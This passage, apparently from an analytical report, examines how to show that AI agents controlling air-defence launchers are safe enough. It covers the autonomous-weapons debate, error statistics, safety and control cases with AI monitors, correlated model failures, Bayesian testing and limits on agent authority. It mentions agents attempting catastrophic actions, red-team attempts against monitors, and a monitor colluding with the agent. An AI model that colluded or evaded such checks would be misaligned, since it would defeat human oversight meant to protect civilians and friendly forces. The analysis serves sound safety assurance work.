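Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross doubt that better tests would solve the problem. In 2021, the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, and would require effective human supervision.

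The reasoning starts from the laws of war, which require a commander to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will strike, or when, can't make those judgments. An average failure rate does not help much, even if it is one in a million, because the commander can't tell from it whether the weapon will fail under the conditions of a particular attack.

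The hypothetical fleet would meet some of these rules because it fires at objects, defends a fixed area and has officers watching. It would have more trouble with predictability, because nobody can fully explain why a large language model classified one track as hostile and a similar one as friendly. A launch gate that limits the area, targets and number of launches would help, because it makes the weapon's effects more predictable even if the model remains opaque. These limits are also close to the Red Cross's restrictions.

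Human Rights Watch goes further and has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force. It argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that a court may have nobody it can fairly hold responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. No test result would answer either objection, because on this view even a weapon with a perfect record would have killed people without anyone deciding that they should die.

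Opponents of a ban, including the US government, reply that existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and requires legal reviews, and that a ban could rule out weapons that would have spared civilians. This reply is stronger against the argument from dignity, where people can weigh the same facts differently, than against the argument from unpredictability. If existing law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, the legal review still needs evidence that a particular AI weapon can be directed at one.

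A ban that depends on predictability would also be hard to apply. Patriot's designers understood its software well enough to explain its classifications, yet its crews did not foresee the ghost tracks. Governments would have to agree how much uncertainty makes a weapon unpredictable, which is much like agreeing how much risk is acceptable.

### Comparing machines with soldiers

Soldiers make mistakes too, and some commit crimes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that the right standard for an autonomous weapon is the conduct of human soldiers rather than perfection. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait longer before it shoots, and it doesn't act out of revenge for a dead friend.

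The history of air defence offers some support. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 1994, two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed 26 people in clear weather.

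Statistics on human error in war seldom measure what a tester needs. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, about a quarter of American combat deaths. That share depends on how many soldiers the enemy killed, so it would have been much lower against a stronger enemy even if the Americans had made just as many mistakes. In a 2006 Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. The survey counted people rather than decisions, and it relied on what they were willing to report.

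Calculating an error rate requires counting every occasion when soldiers could have fired wrongly, including those when they correctly held fire. Armies almost never record these occasions. The Patriot record from 2003 comes closest, but it covers mistakes that the crews and the computer made together.

The military could collect the missing data in a simulator by giving officers the same radar scenes as the AI. If officers made a fatal mistake once in 1,000 decisions, 100,000 decisions would yield about 100 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate within about 20%. A hundred officers who made one decision a minute would need about 17 hours each. About 3,000 AI decisions without a fatal mistake would then be enough to show that the AI was no worse. If officers erred once in 100,000 decisions, the same study would take each of them about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

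Officers in a simulator are rested, safe and expecting something to happen, so they would probably do better than a tired crew in the 23rd hour of a quiet shift. Comparing the AI with them would therefore tend to be too hard on the AI. The comparison could also be too lenient, because assistants that run the same model can all make the same mistake at once, while officers make their mistakes separately.

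Matching the human error rate is also a weaker standard than it seems when the machine acts more often than people did. At the fleet's pace of 1,000 consequential actions a day, an assistant that matched officers who erred once in 1,000 actions would cause a disaster a day on average. Replacing the officer is only one option. Testers could run the same scenes with an officer alone, an officer advised by the assistant, and the assistant under an independent monitor. If the advised officer made the fewest mistakes, showing that the assistant matches an officer working alone would be a poor reason to remove the officer.

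## Combining the evidence for one hypothetical agent

Suppose the military keeps an officer in charge of each launch and adds the other safeguards. The air-defence program would then have test counts for its AI models, a proof for its launch gate and simulator results for its officers, and would need to derive one failure rate from them. Engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, which AI laboratories call a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim about the whole system, split it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

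*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) orders such arguments by difficulty. The easiest is an "inability" case, in which developers argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any plausible situation. An agent with a launch tool plainly could, so its developers must make the harder "control" case, that safeguards would prevent one.

### The top claim and the numbers beneath it

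The fleet's top claim might be that, while the assistants defend their assigned zone with the current model, gate and crews, fewer than one in a million consequential actions is an unmonitored catastrophic action. This is the loosest of the three tolerances. The test results below are invented and are better than any that an AI company has published for a working monitor.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | 95% upper bound |
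|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts a catastrophic action | 30,000 realistic actions with launch tools disabled, no attempts | 1 in 10,000 actions |
| Simple code blocks launches beyond fixed limits | A proof that the gate follows its rules, plus 300 varied attempts, of which 30 broke no rule | 13% get through |
| The AI monitor stops most of the rest | 1,000 red-team attempts that had passed the gate, all stopped | 0.3% get through |
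| An officer vetoes what remains | 100 simulated bad orders, 5 wrongly approved | 10% get through |

Multiplying the bounds gives

0.0001 × 0.13 × 0.003 × 0.10 ≈ 4 in a billion

That is about 250 times better than the top claim requires, and it implies a 1.4% chance of a disaster in ten years. It is still four times too high for a one-in-a-million chance per day, and about 14,000 times too high for the same chance over the fleet's service life.

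The proof rules out bugs in the gate's code, but it doesn't establish the 13%. That figure depends on how many bad launches break a rule, which can only be estimated from a sample of attempts.

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the four is too low could be as high as 20%. To be 95% sure of all four, testers would need 98.75% confidence in each, which takes nearly 50% more clean tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one of the most developed methods for this kind of problem, and says the method should help people compare options even if it cannot deliver an absolute probability for the top claim.

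### When safeguards share a cause

The multiplication also assumes that each safeguard works as well on attempts that have beaten the others as it did in its own test. The red team accounted for this when testing the monitor by using attempts that had already passed the gate, but the officers judged ordinary bad orders rather than the rare ones that had fooled the monitor.

Take two layers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both. The chance that both fail is

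0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. The shared cause accounts for 98% of these joint failures, so engineers who worked only on the other failures would achieve almost nothing.

The nuclear industry has used nearly the same arithmetic for human error since 1983. Its standard handbook assumes that when one person's mistake has a "low" influence on the next person's, 5% of the mistakes carry over. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the 5% never had an empirical basis. They estimated the figure from student operators on a reactor simulator and got between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. At 20%, the two layers above would fail together once in 5,000 attempts. The estimates are rough, since each rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students,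 and every pair listed had at least one joint failure. Even so, an analyst who assumes 5% without measuring it has little evidence for that figure.

In the fleet, the agent, the monitor and the officer might all consult the same list of friendly flights. Suppose one attempt in 200 happens because a friendly jet is missing from that list while it flies inside the gate's permitted zone. All the safeguards let the launch through, and the rate of disasters from this cause alone is

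0.0001 × 0.005 = 5 in 10 million

This is about 130 times the product of the four bounds, or 1.8 disasters in ten years instead of 0.014. The red team would have found nothing wrong if its simulator gave every friendly jet a correct entry. To keep the total within twice the original product, shared causes would have to defeat the whole chain in fewer than one attempt in 26,000. Showing that by testing would take about 77,000 attempts run through the gate, monitor and officers together.

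A shared cause of failure can also be deliberate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a control case can fail if the monitoring model is itself misaligned and colludes with the agent.

For officers, Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace repeated errors to a shared mindset. A second person who sees the same indications tends to form the same wrong picture, as the Patriot crews did with their displays. A different crew or a long interval may not help, but new information does, provided that people don't explain it away. The officer's separate radar therefore protects against repeated errors better than a second officer at the same screen would.

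### Whether different models make different mistakes

The program could buy its monitor from a different company than its agent and hope that the two have different blind spots. The classic test of this idea is the experiment described earlier with 27 versions of one program, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote the versions from the same specification. Each version read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of a million.

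Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

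Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs had the same geometrical error. They used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

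Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures in the million tests fell from 387 to 131, and two-thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. The worst groups failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct an error that most of the programs in a group share.

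A monitor judges actions rather than writing programs, and the nearest large body of evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both an agent and its monitor may therefore reduce the mistakes each makes but increase the proportion of remaining mistakes that they share.

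Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by measuring how well their answers compressed together. On average over ten benchmarks, the most dissimilar pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment in which mixing models gave less than half the reliability gain expected if they failed independently, and concludes that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent.

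None of this gives a figure for launch decisions. Testers could get one by collecting the agent's honest mistakes in the simulator and showing them to the monitor, alongside attacks the red team invents.

### Starting from a justified belief

The bounds so far depend only on counts, but a program may have other good reasons to expect few failures. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the program use those reasons. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the "prior", and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. Nobody can justify a complete prior for very rare failures, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

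Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the least favourable one. If the tests are clean, that prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, the limit the program wants to claim. After n clean tests, the confidence that the true rate is within the limit is at least

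θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Each clean test raises this figure, because a system at the worse rate would have been more likely to fail by then.

Under the rule of three, driverless cars had to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are enough if the assessor begins 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who begins only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires.

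The same formula applies to the fleet. Suppose the engineering goal is one failure in 100 million actions, and the program aims for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean actions needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 14 years |
| 50% | 3 million | 8 years |
| 80% | 1.6 million | 4 years |
| 90% | 750,000 | 2 years |
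| 95% | None | None |

Lowering the assessor's belief from 90% to 80% doubles the testing required, and at 95% the conclusion rests entirely on that belief. The dispute is then about where the belief comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify, and at how many earlier systems with the same verification turned out to be free of faults. They note that earlier versions of the method were for conventional systems, such as nuclear protection systems, which typically come with evidence of sound design and good development practice. Weapons-connected agents have no comparable record. A proof could justify very high confidence that the gate's code follows its rule, but it would provide almost no evidence that the agent, monitor and officer will recognise a friendly jet inside the zone, so a 90% belief for the whole fleet would be hard to defend.

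A program that starts with some confidence that it meets the engineering goal of one in 100 million also cannot use Zhao and colleagues' method to reach the strictest tolerance, however long it tests. Once failures appear, the method can require more testing than the usual ones. In an example with 43 deaths, it required more than ten times as many miles, even with 90% prior confidence.

As a system passes more tests without a failure, confidence in its reliability can eventually fall. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a sceptic who doubts that the tests are independent. The sceptic's confidence rises at first, then keeps falling, because a very long clean run could come from a reliable system or from tests that keep repeating one another.

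### What a model update leaves standing

A new model affects the four supporting claims differently. The gate's proof still holds, since the code does not depend on the agent, although the share of bad launches that break its rules may change. The measured attempt rate applies only to the old model. The new agent's mistakes may be easier or harder for the monitor to spot, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation between models again after every update. Even the officers' result is doubtful if the new agent explains its orders more persuasively.

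Zhao and colleagues' method can count some of the old model's evidence towards the new model. Suppose the old model has completed 750,000 clean actions, which was just enough to support the claim with a 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new model is no worse, the new model needs no further tests. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 200,000 clean actions, or seven months of service. At 80% certainty, it needs about 1.9 million, or more than five years. That is more than the old model needed, because the 90% prior was about the old model and the assessor is only 80% certain that the new one is no worse.

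With a new model each month, the fleet would never catch up even at 99%. The program could update less often, or test each model in simulation before release. It could also rely more on the parts that stay the same, which favours the gate over the monitor.

Moving the fleet has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a driverless-car example in which confidence in the new setting levels off at about 90%, however long the cars ran without failure in the old one. Years of service without failure on one coast would not establish how well the assistants perform on another with different air traffic.

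### How many near misses it takes

Once the fleet is in service, it records near misses, which are attempts that a safeguard stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly tracks precursors, events that could have been the first steps of a severe accident.

If a safeguard misses a share m of attempts, it takes about 3/m recorded attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss (the rule of three). The times below assume one attempt every ten days.

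| Miss rate to detect | Recorded attempts needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 10 months |
| 1% | 300 | 8 years |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 82 years |

These times apply to whichever safeguard acts first. If the gate stops 90% of attempts, the AI monitor sees one every 100 days and would take 82 years to see 300. If the monitor then misses 0.3% of those, a genuine bad order would reach an officer about once in 90 years. Better outer safeguards therefore leave less evidence about the inner ones and give the officers less practice. Crews would have to plant simulated attempts among ordinary orders, with the launchers disconnected, to find out whether the officers still catch them.

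Near misses are more useful for noticing that the agent has changed. The fleet would normally record nine in 90 days. It would record 15 or more only 4% of the time by chance, but 79% of the time if the attempt rate had doubled. Fifteen near misses in 90 days would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an investigation, although a fleet with monthly updates would be running its third model by the end of that period.

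The records have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, imagine a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two dangerous misses and two needless interventions. They show that if the log recorded only "four failures", even cautious-looking calculations from it could be too optimistic. They also note that an intervention destroys evidence of whether it was needed, since a car that brakes safely might have been safe without braking. Air defence has less of this problem when a safeguard blocks a launch, because the target's later behaviour shows whether it was a friendly jet flying home or a real missile.

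Analysts must also not let a large number of old tests obscure the new records. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a standard way to update a safeguard's estimated success rate, which is to add successes in service to earlier successes and divide by all trials. Suppose the monitor stopped all 1,000 red-team attempts but only 30 of the first 36 real ones, and officers caught the other six. The pooled estimate is 1,030/1,036, or 99.4%, while the real attempts alone suggest 83%. Six failures in 36 would be almost impossible at the tested rate, so the analysts should conclude that the red team's attempts were unlike the real ones and give the old result much less weight.

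### Giving the agent less authority

All of these methods are meant to show that a given failure rate is low enough. The program can also change the design so that a higher failure rate is acceptable, or so that the agent can no longer take the dangerous action.

The most effective change is to remove the agent's access to its worst actions. The fleet's assistants might be able to fire only at ballistic missiles, with no tool for firing at anything that flies like an aircraft. Engineers could then make something close to an inability case for deliberate shots at aircraft by checking permissions and wiring instead of running millions of tests. That case would not cover every accident, because a false missile track can still send an interceptor towards a friendly jet, as happened in 2003.

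Commanders would lose their current ability to respond quickly to cruise missiles and drones, because an officer would have to engage them one by one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that people are too slow when several missiles arrive at once, some faster than sound, which is why the US Navy gave its Aegis ships and close-in guns an automatic mode decades ago.

Limiting how many actions the agent can take reduces the testing needed when the tolerance covers a day or a service life. Suppose the assistants may launch only during a declared attack, and that this means 1,000 launches in ten years instead of 3.65 million consequential actions. The strictest tolerance then permits one failure in a billion launches. Demonstrating this takes 3 billion tests without a failure, down from 11 trillion. A thousand simulated copies, each taking ten seconds per decision, could finish in less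 than a year if the simulator were good enough. At the shared-cause failure rate from the example above, the expected number of disasters would fall from 1.8 to 0.0005 without any improvement in the model.

That last figure is too low, because jamming, confusion and enemy deception are worst during an attack. If the failure rate were 100 times higher then, the expected number would be 0.05. The restriction also leaves the fleet slow to respond to a surprise first strike, before anyone has declared an attack. If the gate also kept its cap of 20 launches an hour, an enemy could use up that allowance with 20 cheap drones and then send missiles.

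Adding delay gives the other safeguards time to work. If an extra 30 seconds cut the officers' miss rate from 10% to 2%, the product of the four bounds would fall by a factor of five. By Whaley and Kelly's reasoning, the wait helps only if new information arrives during it, such as another radar's track or an answer from the aircraft. In those 30 seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes nine kilometres closer, and one flying at 1,000 metres a second comes 30 kilometres closer. There might be time to wait if the threat is a slow drone detected far out, but the same delay could be fatal with a ballistic missile. An agent that plans strikes on fixed targets could often wait an hour with little disadvantage.

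Finally, the launcher could require a physical key that only a person can turn, on a circuit as isolated from the agent's network as the coded lock described earlier. No error or manipulation of the agent could then fire a missile by itself. In Knight and Leveson's specification, by contrast, the launch button stayed locked until the software unlocked it.

The key-holder could still turn the key on bad advice. The reference page *SPAR-H* says American nuclear analysts start from an error rate of one in 100 for diagnosing a situation, before adjusting for stress and lack of time. If 5% of the errors that reach the key-holder also carry over into the key-holder's own judgment, that rate rises to about 6%. The key-holder would then stop about 94 of every 100 bad launches that got that far, instead of 99.

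Commanders can already get much the same effect by ordering "weapons hold", which requires a person to authorise each engagement. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* recommends this order for autonomous systems in crowded cities. A key enforces the order physically, but it needs a person at the launcher or a secure link to one. NDU Press (2017) lists smaller crews, faster reactions and the ability to work without communications among the main advantages of autonomy, and requiring a key sacrifices some of each. During a long alert, tired crews might leave the keys turned, which would restore the fleet's speed but remove the protection.
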